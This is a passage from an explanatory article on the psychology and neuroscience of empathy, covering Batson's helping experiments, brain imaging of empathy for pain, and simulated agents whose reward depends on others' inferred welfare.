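Hernandez-Lallement's team raises the same doubt about its own experiment. A rat could switch levers just to avoid hearing its neighbour's squeals. Rats also switch levers to avoid loud noises or bright lights, so switching alone does not show sympathy.

The psychologist Daniel Batson separated two motives for helping a victim by giving people the chance to leave. Someone who wants to stop feeling upset will help or leave, whichever is easier, but leaving doesn't satisfy someone who wants the victim to be better off.

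In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 students each watched a young woman called Elaine react badly to a series of electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. The experimenter then asked whether the student would take her place. Half the students had already watched as much as they had agreed to and could leave. The others would have to keep watching if they refused. To vary how much sympathy the students felt, the experimenters gave each of them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either similar to the student's own or very different. These are the percentages who offered to take the shocks.

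| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little in common with Elaine mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer. Those who felt similar to her helped whether or not they would have had to watch. Batson expected this result if the first group wanted relief for themselves and the second wanted relief for her. In a 1983 follow-up, his team sorted people by whether they reported feeling mainly upset or mainly compassionate, and found much the same pattern. But when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, even compassionate people were less willing to help if they could easily leave. A *w* above zero can still be too small to outweigh what the helper would suffer or lose, as with the rats that would give up one pellet but not two.

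Defenders of egoism, the view that people ultimately help only for their own sake, had several replies. A person can leave the room and go on thinking about Elaine, so leaving may be a poor escape for anyone who feels strongly about her. Sympathetic people may also expect to feel guiltier if they abandon her. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that sympathetic people are sad and help to cheer themselves up. In their experiment, people helped less if they believed that a pill had temporarily stopped their mood from changing, so that helping couldn't improve it. In later experiments by Batson's team, sympathetic people still helped when they expected their mood to improve anyway.

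The reply about thinking of Elaine afterwards is the most interesting here because it more or less describes sympathy as defined so far. If her pain is still unpleasant to someone who can no longer see or hear her, the unpleasantness comes from their estimate of her welfare, not from the sight of her wincing. A sceptic can still say that such a person would be just as happy to forget about her. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some people to believe that they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Those who felt sympathy still helped. This doesn't rule out that they helped for some other benefit to themselves, but it is evidence against the idea that they only wanted to stop thinking about the person.

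Chen and colleagues describe a rat version of Batson's experiment. A free rat shared an arena with a trapped one, and a dark room was next to the arena. The door to this room was closed for some free rats and open for others, which could then get away from the trapped rat without helping it. Rats with an open door took longer to free the trapped one.

This suggests that rats open the restrainer at least partly to relieve their own discomfort, which they can also do by leaving. But rats like dark places anyway, and a rat enjoying a dark room will be slow to do anything else. Timing how long rats take to reach chocolate with the dark room open and closed would show how much of the delay is unrelated to the trapped rat. The experiment also lacks the comparison that made Batson's informative, since in people the chance to leave made a large difference only to those who felt little sympathy. One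 could compare rats that have been trapped themselves with rats that haven't, or cagemates with strangers. If some of them freed the other rat just as quickly with the dark room open as with it closed, it would be much harder to argue that rats help only to escape their own distress.

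## Brain imaging and clinical cases of empathy for pain

Unlike rats, which can't report whether they free a cagemate for its sake or their own, people can at least rate how unpleasant it is to see somebody hurt. They can do this while a scanner records their brain activity. Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the brain's blood supply and so gives a rough, slightly delayed picture of which regions are more active.

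### Couples in a scanner

Tania Singer and colleagues scanned one member of a couple, the volunteer, while the other stayed in the same room. In some trials the volunteer got a painful shock, and in others the volunteer saw a signal that their partner was getting one. *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004) reports that the anterior insula, the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum became active in both cases. The sensorimotor cortex, the back of the insula and a part of the cingulate further back responded only to the volunteer's own pain. People with higher empathy scores had more activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate.

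Singer's team concluded that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain but not its sensory side, such as where it hurts. Jeon's later experiments on mice also suggested this, because contagion depended on the parts of the thalamus involved in unpleasantness.

The signal had meaning only because the volunteers had learned what it stood for. They responded without seeing a wince or hearing a cry, so an innate detector for such cues can't explain the response. The experiment resembles the telephone call from a grieving friend in this respect.

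The basic finding is very reliable. Ochsner (2008) lists experiments that found activity in the same two regions when people saw signals like those Singer used, videos of a stranger's finger being pricked, or photographs of faces in pain. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* pooled scans of 1,112 people watching others in pain and again found activity in both regions. Researchers disagree about what the overlap means.

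### Why overlap in a scan need not mean shared neurons

A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) points out that each voxel covers thousands of neurons. If 300 neurons in a voxel respond to a person's own pain and a different 300 respond to the sight of someone else's, the voxel will show the same level of activity in both cases, even though no neuron is active in both.

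Even if the same neurons did respond, they might not represent pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, cite an analysis of over 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and anterior cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. A shock to oneself and a shock to one's partner are both important and unpleasant events, so a region that responded to any such event would produce Singer's result.

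Much of the response seems general in this way. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* compared scans of people empathising with pain and with other kinds of distress. Parts of the left anterior insula and the cingulate were active for both, though some parts of these regions were more active for pain.

Researchers at University College London and the University of Reading found the "pain matrix", the pattern of brain activity usually associated with pain, in people born unable to feel pain (Imaging Technology News, 2016). Conversely, one neurological patient with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain still felt pain, at times excessively. Activity in these regions is therefore a poor sign that someone is in pain, and so a poor sign that they are sharing someone else's pain.

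### Patterns that separate felt from witnessed pain

Krishnan's team tried to avoid this problem by looking at patterns across many voxels. In a simplified example, a person's own pain raises activity by 3 units in voxel A and 1 in voxel B, while seeing someone else's pain raises it by 1 in A and 3 in B. Both voxels are active in both cases, with an average increase of 2, so an ordinary brain map would show complete overlap. But subtracting B from A gives +2 for felt pain and −2 for witnessed pain.

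In the main experiment, 28 volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot. In other trials they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies. They rated the intensity each time, and the average ratings were about the same for heat and pictures.

The researchers then scored the scans with two formulas, each a weighted sum of activity across much of the brain. They took the formula for felt pain from earlier research on painful heat. They built the one for witnessed pain from the volunteers' responses to the pictures, always testing it on a volunteer whose data they had left out. They tested whether each formula scored a volunteer's most intense trials higher than the mildest ones.

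| Formula | Correct for heat | Correct for pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Witnessed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% is significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, so each formula worked perfectly for one kind of pain and no better than guessing for the other. The formula for felt pain gave most weight to the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and areas that receive signals from the body. The one for witnessed pain relied on the amygdala and on a network, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions.

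In a smaller experiment, 15 people received electric shocks and saw pictures of others in pain. The felt-pain formula again responded more to the shocks, and the witnessed-pain formula responded more to the pictures.

This makes it hard to argue that the overlap in ordinary brain maps comes from shared pain. Imagining the injuries happening to one's own body should, if anything, have made the two conditions more alike. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that no neurons are shared. If neurons like the emotional mirror neurons in rats are scattered among thousands of others, a formula that works on whole voxels could easily miss them. Within the anterior cingulate alone, even a formula trained on the pictures couldn't reliably distinguish severe from mild injuries in them, so its failure on heat is unsurprising. The researchers acknowledge that another method would have been more likely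 to find shared patterns.

Earlier researchers had found patterns of brain activity common to felt and witnessed pain, but Krishnan and colleagues note that disgust, unfairness and unpleasant pictures produced them too. Witnessed pain may still have its own pattern, as *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific neural representations* found one that responded to injuries and to faces in pain but not to other upsetting pictures. In 2025, *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* described the idea of shared pain as a former consensus facing significant challenges.

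For reward, though, it may not matter much whether the shared part is pain, since a general signal that something bad is happening could serve as punishment just as well.

Electrodes inside the brain can settle some questions that scanners can't, but doctors place them only in patients who need them for treatment. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes recordings from neurological patients in which some anterior cingulate neurons responded both when the patient felt a painful stimulus and when they watched someone else receive it. Shared neurons therefore probably exist in people as well as in rats. But Krishnan and colleagues note that only a small minority of neurons in this region respond to pain, so such cells could account for only a small part of the overlap in the scans. The recordings also can't show whether these cells affect behavior.

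### Lowering one's own pain with a placebo

If people process their own pain and other people's pain with the same mechanisms, changing their response to one should also change their response to the other. Rütgen and colleagues tested this by giving 49 people an inactive pill that they presented as a powerful painkiller. Another 53 people got no pill. Everyone then received electric shocks in the scanner and watched another person in the room receive them. The volunteers knew that nothing had changed the other person's pain.

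People who had taken the placebo pill rated both their own shocks and the other person's as less painful, and found the other person's less unpleasant to witness. The effects were moderate, with the groups differing by 0.79 standard deviations for their own pain, 0.52 for the other person's and 0.44 for unpleasantness. The left anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate were less active in the placebo group, whoever got the shock. In the right anterior insula, the reduction was significant only for the volunteer's own shocks.

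Placebo painkillers work partly by making the brain release its own opioids. In a second experiment, Rütgen's team gave the placebo to 50 people, half of whom also received naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The naltrexone group rated their own shocks as more painful than the placebo-only group did, so the placebo had largely stopped working. They also rated the other person's pain as greater and more unpleasant to watch.

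This experiment helps to rule out the possibility that people who think they have taken a painkiller give low ratings throughout because they assume the experimenters want them to. Both groups had the same reason to assume this, but only the group without naltrexone gave low ratings.

Another explanation is harder to exclude. The volunteers could not directly know how much the shock hurt someone else, so they may have estimated it from their own pain. If the last shock felt like a 4, then 4 is a sensible first guess for the other person. They should have corrected for the pill, but people often correct too little for such differences. Naltrexone would undo this effect as well, because it restores the volunteers' own pain, on which they based their estimates.

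The two kinds of rating correspond roughly to parts of the earlier formula. "How painful was it for the other person?" measures the welfare estimate, and "How unpleasant was it for you?" measures something closer to *w* × the estimate. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the placebo lowers the estimated pain from 6 to 5. The unpleasantness then falls from 3 to 2.5 without any change in *w*. A yardstick would therefore explain why both ratings fell. It would also be a kind of self-trained predictor, though it would use pain from the last few minutes as well as from a lifetime.

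Attempts to repeat and extend the work have had mixed results. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* confirmed that a placebo lowers people's own pain. It did not find the drop in their ratings of another person's pain, only a small drop in how unpleasant that pain was to watch. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found no effect specific to bodily sensation when people saw lifelike pictures of pain. Their study came from the same Vienna laboratory as Rütgen's.

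The newest experiment from that laboratory did not rely on participants believing they had taken a painkiller. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, and told them that both pills were meant to improve the scanner's signal. The researchers expected naltrexone to make people more sensitive to their own pain and to other people's.

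Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else get shocked. The drug did not significantly change their estimates of how much the other person was suffering, or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

Braunstein and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that own pain and unpleasantness moved together, even though they moved in the wrong direction. That seems fair, but it is weak evidence. Earlier research found that when the opioid system isn't already active, naltrexone can raise pain, lower it or have no effect, for unknown reasons. The effects were small, and a fault with the scanner's timing left the team with no usable images.

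Naltrexone reduced the unpleasantness people felt at another person's pain by 0.36 standard deviations and their estimates of that pain by 0.21. With 35 people, the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance, so these results don't establish that naltrexone lowered *w*.

### People who have never felt pain

A placebo lowers pain for an hour or so, whereas people with congenital insensitivity to pain have abnormal pain fibres and have never felt it. They provide a natural test of the self-trained predictor, because they have no pain of their own to learn from. If people could estimate others' pain only by learning from their own, those with the condition should see someone's broken leg as damage but not as painful.

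In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how patients with congenital insensitivity to pain judge the pain of others. The patients rated painful situations described in words much like other people did, and they inferred pain from facial expressions about as readily. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings and were less upset than other people.

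These results fit the idea that people combine several sources to judge another person's pain. The patients had presumably learned from parents and doctors that burns and fractures hurt, which is enough to rate a described injury. They could read faces either through an innate response or because they had grimaced from fear or grief themselves. An observer who sees an injury without a description, cry or facial expression can still draw on their own experience of pain, which the patients lacked.

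Among patients who had never felt pain, those with higher scores for emotional empathy compensated better and judged other people's pain to be greater. People who feel pain normally showed no such link. Danziger's team concluded that someone can perceive and care about another's pain without having felt any, but may badly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing.

Danziger and colleagues then scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes the team's prediction that the patients would have less activity in the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate. *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both regions became active in the patients too. Danziger and colleagues argued that this activity may reflect how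 upsetting the scene is rather than a replay of the observer's own pain.

The two groups also differed in other ways. More activity in these regions was associated with more physical arousal in people who feel pain normally, but not in the patients. Only in the patients were empathy scores associated with activity in areas along the midline of the brain involved in taking another person's perspective. *Walking a fine line* specifies that these areas included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The patients may have been working out what the person in the video felt, while the others were also reacting physically.

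People born without a limb seem to do something similar. Their anterior insula responds when they see that limb injured in someone else. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes the conclusion that they rely on inference where others can rely on resonance.

These cases rule out a predictor that can learn about pain only by feeling it, but not Byrnes's version, which learns from bodily states more generally, such as arousal. The patients have been frightened, lonely and bereaved, and Jarrett suggests they may have drawn on such experiences. If a patient's concept of "this is awful" was active at a funeral, the predictor could learn to respond to it, and then respond again when the sight of a stranger's broken leg activated the same concept. Testing Byrnes's version would require someone who had never felt bad in any way, and there is probably no such person.

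### Judging someone whose pain is unlike one's own

A predictor trained on the observer's own experience should also make mistakes when an ordinary observer judges the feelings of an unusual person. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009), in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, tested this with photographs of patients' hands and arms being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton bud. They told 23 volunteers that some of the patients had a rare neurological disease that made a needle feel like a harmless touch and a cotton bud hurt, while the others had ordinary sensations.

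The volunteers managed the reversal fairly well, rating the cotton bud as painful for the unusual patients. The volunteers' anterior insula and cingulate responded much as they did to a needle in an ordinary patient. Since a cotton bud has no innate link to pain and had never hurt the volunteers, the response must have depended on what they believed the patient felt.

The volunteers knew that the needle didn't hurt the unusual patients, but they still rated it as more painful than a cotton bud on an ordinary patient, and it distressed them more. When they had to say whether a facial expression matched the patient's feelings, they were wrong 8.7% of the time for these harmless needles and 0.6% for harmless touches. Brain regions involved in control and in distinguishing oneself from others also became more active, notably the right inferior frontal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.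 Lamm and colleagues suggest that the volunteers had to suppress their own reaction to needles. The statistical threshold for these comparisons was lenient, so some of the smaller differences may be false positives.

This is close to what the two predictors in Byrnes's example of the tyrannical boss would produce. The visual predictor would respond to a needle whatever the patient feels, and the other would respond to the belief that a patient is in pain, even if the cause is a cotton bud. The experiment wasn't designed to test Byrnes's theory, but it does show that people can correct a self-centred guess when they have better information, though not completely.

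Practice can also change the reaction. Lamm and colleagues describe an experiment in which physicians who practise acupuncture watched needles enter someone's body. Areas of their prefrontal cortex became active, but the usual pain-related regions did not. The physicians had seen many needles do no harm, so this may be an example of the unlearning that Byrnes expects. They may also just have been good at staying calm.

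The brain's response to another person's pain also depends on attention. In another part of the experiment, Lamm's team asked the volunteers to check the photographs for oddities such as a missing needle tip. During this task, the pain-related regions showed no response to the injections, even at a very lenient threshold. This may be partly because the photographs appeared for less than a second. Even so, seeing a needle in someone's arm isn't always enough to produce a response, and observers may also have to think about what the person feels.

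More recent research has used real disabilities instead of an invented disease. In *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions*, Watanabe and Kuruma (2025) showed able-bodied people videos of stroke patients who were paralysed on one side. Viewers had stronger negative feelings when a patient grasped something with the affected hand than with the unaffected one. They had more positive feelings when the affected hand grasped another person's hand than when it grasped a bottle. The patients may not have felt the same way, since an observer can empathise strongly with a feeling that the other person doesn't have.

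### Rivals, cheats and people who get paid

In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues published an experiment on football fans that addressed *w* more directly. Each fan saw a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks, and could then choose to take on some of that person's pain. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that the left anterior insula responded more to the pain of a fellow supporter. The stronger this response was, the more willing fans were to share a fellow supporter's pain rather than a rival's.

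When a rival was in pain, activity rose instead in the right ventral striatum, a region that often responds to reward. Fans with more of this activity, and a lower opinion of the rival, were less likely to help.

The simplest reading is that *w* was positive for a fellow supporter and negative for a rival, as it would be if it depended on a friend-or-enemy signal. However, activity in the ventral striatum doesn't reflect only pleasure. Relief was a plausible explanation for the rise in rats' dopamine when a neighbour was shocked, and a fan might also be relieved that someone else got the shock. But the fan should have been just as relieved when the victim supported the fan's own team. The fans' low opinion of the rival also makes pleasure at the rival's pain more believable here than in the rats.

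Similar differences appear between ethnic groups. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and white volunteers watched videos of Chinese and white faces being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton swab. The anterior cingulate responded more to the needle than to the swab only when the face belonged to the volunteer's own group. The volunteers may have cared less about people from the other group, but they may instead have paid less attention to unfamiliar faces or found them harder to read, which would affect the welfare estimate.

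*Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* mentions that the brain's response to someone's pain shrinks if that person has cheated in an economic game, and also if the observer hears that the person is getting a lot of money for the pain. The reasons are probably different. A cheat's shock hurts as much as anyone's, so observers presumably care less about it, which means a lower *w*. Someone who is well paid may be better off overall despite the shock, so observers may care just as much but be less worried. A scan of the anterior insula can't distinguish a *w* of 0.5 applied to a welfare loss of 2 from a *w* of 0.25 applied to a loss of 4.

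### Psychopathy and the instruction to feel

Studying people with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, may help test whether activity of this kind produces concern. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched videos of emotional interactions between hands. The participants also experienced similar interactions themselves so that the researchers could locate the brain regions involved. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, the videos included a hand being hurt.

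When the offenders simply watched the videos, these regions responded less than in the other group. Then the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in them, and the difference between the groups became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that the offenders could produce vicarious activity but were less inclined to do so spontaneously.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* makes a related criticism of older experiments, most of which only asked people to look at pictures. Someone who is able to react may still respond weakly in such a test because they aren't paying attention or see no reason to react.

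One sentence from an experimenter probably didn't make the offenders care about strangers. If it didn't, vicarious activity can rise to nearly normal levels while *w* stays low, much as a torturer can picture a victim's pain in detail. Alternatively, the offenders might be more concerned for other people if they thought about those people's feelings more often. In Byrnes's terms, the reflex that draws attention to other people would be weak, but the circuit behind it would still work. Researchers could test this by having offenders choose between earning money and sparing a stranger from shocks, with and without the instruction. If the instruction changed their brain activity but not their choices, the vicarious activity would have little to do with concern.

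Choices of this kind do have some connection with callousness in dementia, which can change people's social behaviour. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia patients* (2025) found that patients who were less averse to harming others had more egocentric and callous traits. The link between aversion to harming themselves and psychopathic traits as a whole was not statistically significant, but its estimated slope was about three quarters as large (−0.0063, against −0.0083 for harming others). Some of these patients may therefore have become less sensitive to harm in general, not just to harm to other people.

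### From brain activity to motivation

Brain activity helps predict who will help others. In Hein's experiment, anterior insula activity, together with how much concern people reported, best predicted whether they would help a fellow supporter. Simpler measures can also predict helping. *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping* used changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat from arousal.

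But insula activity can predict who helps without explaining why they help. A fan whose insula responds strongly may be helping mainly to relieve their own distress, and a scan can't rule that out unless the fan also has an easy way to leave, as some of Batson's students did. A scan also can't show that the activity is rewarding or punishing, because a region that only marks an event as important would also be more active in people who go on to help. The best evidence that the activity is punishing would be that people change what they do to avoid it, as Jeon's mice learned to fear the chamber where they had watched another mouse get shocks.

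Experiments that alter the response to another person's pain and then offer a choice come closer to measuring motivation. Braunstein and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hartmann's team in which a placebo painkiller made people less willing to make a sacrifice to reduce another person's pain. This suggests that the link between one's own pain and other people's affects behaviour as well as ratings. The result doesn't show which part of the link the placebo weakened. People may have cared less about the other person's pain, or they may have cared just as much but given up less because they believed the shock was mild.

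## Simulated agents rewarded by the states they infer in others

Researchers can't directly observe *w* or the welfare estimate in people and rats. In a simulated agent, they write the reward in code, so they can set *w* to zero and keep the estimate, or scramble the estimate and keep *w*, and then retrain the agent from scratch.

The agents are small neural networks in very simple worlds, where another agent's welfare may be a single number that represents its energy. These simulations can show what a mechanism would do, but not whether any brain uses it.

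### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, simulated a robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every time step in which it keeps working. When the two collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat disappears. A selfish robot benefits from harming the cat, since the cat is the only danger in the room.

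The robot learns to predict its future reward from the positions of things around it. The program estimates the cat's future reward by making a copy of the room in which the robot and the cat have swapped places, then applying the robot's predictions to that copy. The robot acts on a weighted average of the two estimates. The more weight the researchers gave to the cat, the fewer cats the robot harmed, but the longer it took to learn to survive. In another simulation, a robot and a human collected batteries, and each additional battery was worth less to its owner than the one before. Their shares were most equal when the robot gave the human's reward the same weight as its own.

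The researchers had to program the swap by hand, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The swap also assumes that the other individual likes what the robot likes. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not be.

Five years later, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues tried to relax this assumption in *EMOTE*. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can still understand a liquorice lover by imagining that person eating chocolate. Similarly, in their program, a neural network alters the scene in front of the other agent just enough that the learner would itself choose the action the other agent took. The learner then values the altered scene as if it were its own.

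In their games, each agent collects pellets of its own colour, and the network mostly learned to change the other agent's pellets to the learner's colour. In one game, only the learner could open a door that trapped the other agent. The better of two versions opened it in 99% of games, compared with 44% for a selfish learner. When the door trapped just one of the other agent's pellets, the same version opened it in only 40% of games, compared with 9% for a selfish learner. The method requires every goal of the other agent to have a counterpart among the learner's own, so it would work poorly if one agent collected things and the other liked to explore.

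### Two agents and one supply of food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) starts from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In its simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, always has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

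Each agent has a drive, a number that measures how far its body is from its ideal state. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. The possessor's reward at each step is proportional to how much its drive has just fallen. To make the partner's condition matter, Yoshida and Man gave the possessor a combined drive:

**D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner**

Drive is roughly welfare with the sign reversed, so the 0.5 is the coupling weight *w*.

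Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food instead of eating it, it takes a 10% risk of its own energy dropping, an expected loss of about 0.3. The partner's drive falls by about 2.9, which adds about 1.5 to the possessor's reward if *w* is 0.5. Looking only one step ahead, the possessor should pass the food if *w* is above about 0.1. If *w* is zero, passing food can only harm the possessor, however hungry the partner is.

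Yoshida and Man trained possessors with and without the coupling, and varied whether they could see their partner's energy. Only the coupled possessors kept both agents alive for long. Without the coupling, possessors that could see their partner's energy did no better than those that couldn't. Coupled possessors that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

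The same pattern appeared when the agents had to move around. In one world, both agents roamed a field, and accidents occasionally left one too weak to move. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for a stranded partner, while uncoupled ones did not.

It isn't very surprising that observation alone failed, since the possessor had almost nothing to gain by helping. Helping can prolong the simulation, which ends if the partner starves, but a longer life brings the possessor little extra reward. The possessor is rewarded when its drive falls, so it loses roughly as much by getting hungry as it gains by eating.

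The failure is also only a weak test of Millidge's claim that concern arises automatically from a learned reward model. Millidge expects concern to extend to others when their states activate the same concepts as one's own. In these agents, the partner's energy arrives as a separate input, so we have no particular reason to expect the network to treat the two alike.

### A decoder trained on the agent's own expressions

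So far the possessor either observed its partner's state directly or had the partner's true drive included in its reward. Yoshida and Man then removed this access and made the possessor infer its partner's state from an outward expression, which stands for something like a face.

A small neural network with fixed, random connections turns an agent's energy into its expression, a list of five numbers. Both agents have the same network. The possessor can observe its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to estimate energy from expression, reducing the squared difference between the estimate and its actual energy. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression, calculates the partner's drive from the estimated energy, and adds half of that drive to its own.

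This is almost the simplest kind of self-trained predictor. The possessor never learns its partner's true energy, but its own body provides all the correct answers needed to train the decoder.

Yoshida and Man tested this in a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and a piece of food restores 0.1, enough for 33 steps. Fetching a piece and delivering it takes about ten steps, so the possessor has time to feed both. The simulation ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. These are the average numbers of steps before that happened, over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

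| How the possessor used its partner's expression | Decoder trained | Decoder untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observed only, as decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled to reward only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Possessors that had no coupling and observed the raw expression without decoding it lasted 356 steps. A partner that starts at the ideal energy of 0 and never eats would last 333 steps, so possessors without the coupling apparently gave their partners almost nothing.

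### Why did an untrained decoder help?

The right-hand column casts some doubt on the idea that the possessor helps because it has learned to read its partner. An untrained decoder has random connections, so its output should be meaningless. Yet coupled possessors with untrained decoders kept both agents going several times longer than possessors with no coupling. When the partner's state was coupled to reward but not observed, training the decoder gave no advantage beyond the margin of error.

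Yoshida and Man did not expect this. They note that it didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and suggest it may have to do with energy being a continuous quantity in the row of squares.

One possible explanation is that a random decoder still responds to the partner's expression, which depends on the partner's energy. Its output therefore changes as the partner gets hungrier. In some runs it happens to change in the right direction, so the possessor is rewarded for feeding its partner even though the decoded energy is wrong. In other runs it changes in the wrong direction, which gives the possessor a reason to let its partner starve. The very wide margins of error fit such a mixture of long and short runs. But a random decoder should then sometimes have worked in the food-sharing task too. Checking whether the decoder's output followed the partner's energy in each run would test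 this explanation.

A smaller simulation suggests that the signal has to carry at least some information about the partner. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the two tasks with an agent that plans by fixed formulas instead of learning, so one can inspect every step. The agent chooses whatever it predicts will be best for its own internal state. Coupling adds the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own before it plans.

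When Sanyal replaced the partner's energy with an incorrect signal, the agent stopped helping, just as it did when Sanyal switched off the coupling. The agent kept helping after a sham operation that changed nothing. The result is only loosely comparable with Yoshida and Man's, since Sanyal's agent couldn't learn to use an odd signal.

Sanyal also let the simulation continue after the partner's death, which removes any hidden incentive to keep the partner alive. The agent still ignored the partner when it could observe the partner's state but was not coupled to it. Sanyal acknowledges that this follows from the design, because without the coupling nothing about the partner can affect the agent's score.

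The coupling weight *w* needed to make the agent help depended on the situation. In a single choice between eating and passing food, with the agent's energy at 0.55 and the partner's at 0.20, the agent passed the food only when the weight was above about 0.91. In a longer task, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough. When Sanyal raised the energy that both agents used up, no weight up to 1 led the agent to rescue its partner in time. This dependence on the situation is another reason not to infer *w* directly from the number of rats that free a cagemate.

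### Judging others with a model of one's own reward

Yoshida and Man's possessor infers its partner's bodily state from the partner's expression. An agent could instead watch what happens to another agent and estimate how rewarding that would have been for itself. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose built agents that do this in groups of up to twelve in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026).

Earlier researchers had made simulated agents cooperate by giving each one access to the others' rewards, which nobody has outside a simulation. In the new work, agent *i* learns a model *f* of its own reward and applies it to agent *j*:

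**estimated reward of *j* = *f*ᵢ(*o*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, *o*′ⱼ)**

Here *o*ⱼ is what agent *j* observed, *a*ⱼ is what it did, and *o*′ⱼ is what it observed next. Agent *i* trains *f*ᵢ only on its own experience, by reducing the squared difference between the reward *f*ᵢ predicts and the reward agent *i* received. If agent *i* has received a reward of 1 for eating an apple, it will estimate that agent *j* also receives about 1 for eating an apple.

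This *f* is a learned reward model in the sense of the earlier sections. Agent *i* never trains it on what happens to others, so the model can't learn that their apples bring agent *i* no reward. This avoids the unlearning that, in Byrnes's theory, brains have to prevent. But an agent that spends all its time on unrewarded work may stop meeting apples and forget how to recognise what they are worth to others. Mohamed and colleagues therefore let each agent keep retraining on a store of its own past rewards.

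The agents then need some concern for others. Benevolent agents value the average of the others' recent rewards, which is like having a positive *w* for everyone. Inequity-averse agents dislike being ahead of others and may also dislike being behind. An agent that dislikes both has a positive *w* for those worse off than itself and a negative *w* for those better off.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried two ways of using the estimates. Some agents add the concern to their reward. Others keep their reward unchanged but, when updating their behaviour, give more credit to actions that coincided with good outcomes for others.

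### Three games and who came out of them with nothing

In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent waiting at the door gains 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. Selfish agents never learned to pull. Inequity-averse agents using their own reward models reached 17, as did agents with access to everyone's true rewards. An agent could recognize the benefit of pulling because it had learned the value of an open door from its own exits.

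But the same three agents pulled the lever in every round, losing 1 each time, while the same two left with 10. To share the losses more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of how everyone had done in past rounds and made further gains less rewarding for agents that had been ahead. With this record, even the worst-off agent gained about 1.3 per round on average. The total fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull. Each pulled on about 35% of first steps, so exactly three pulled together on only 18% of them.

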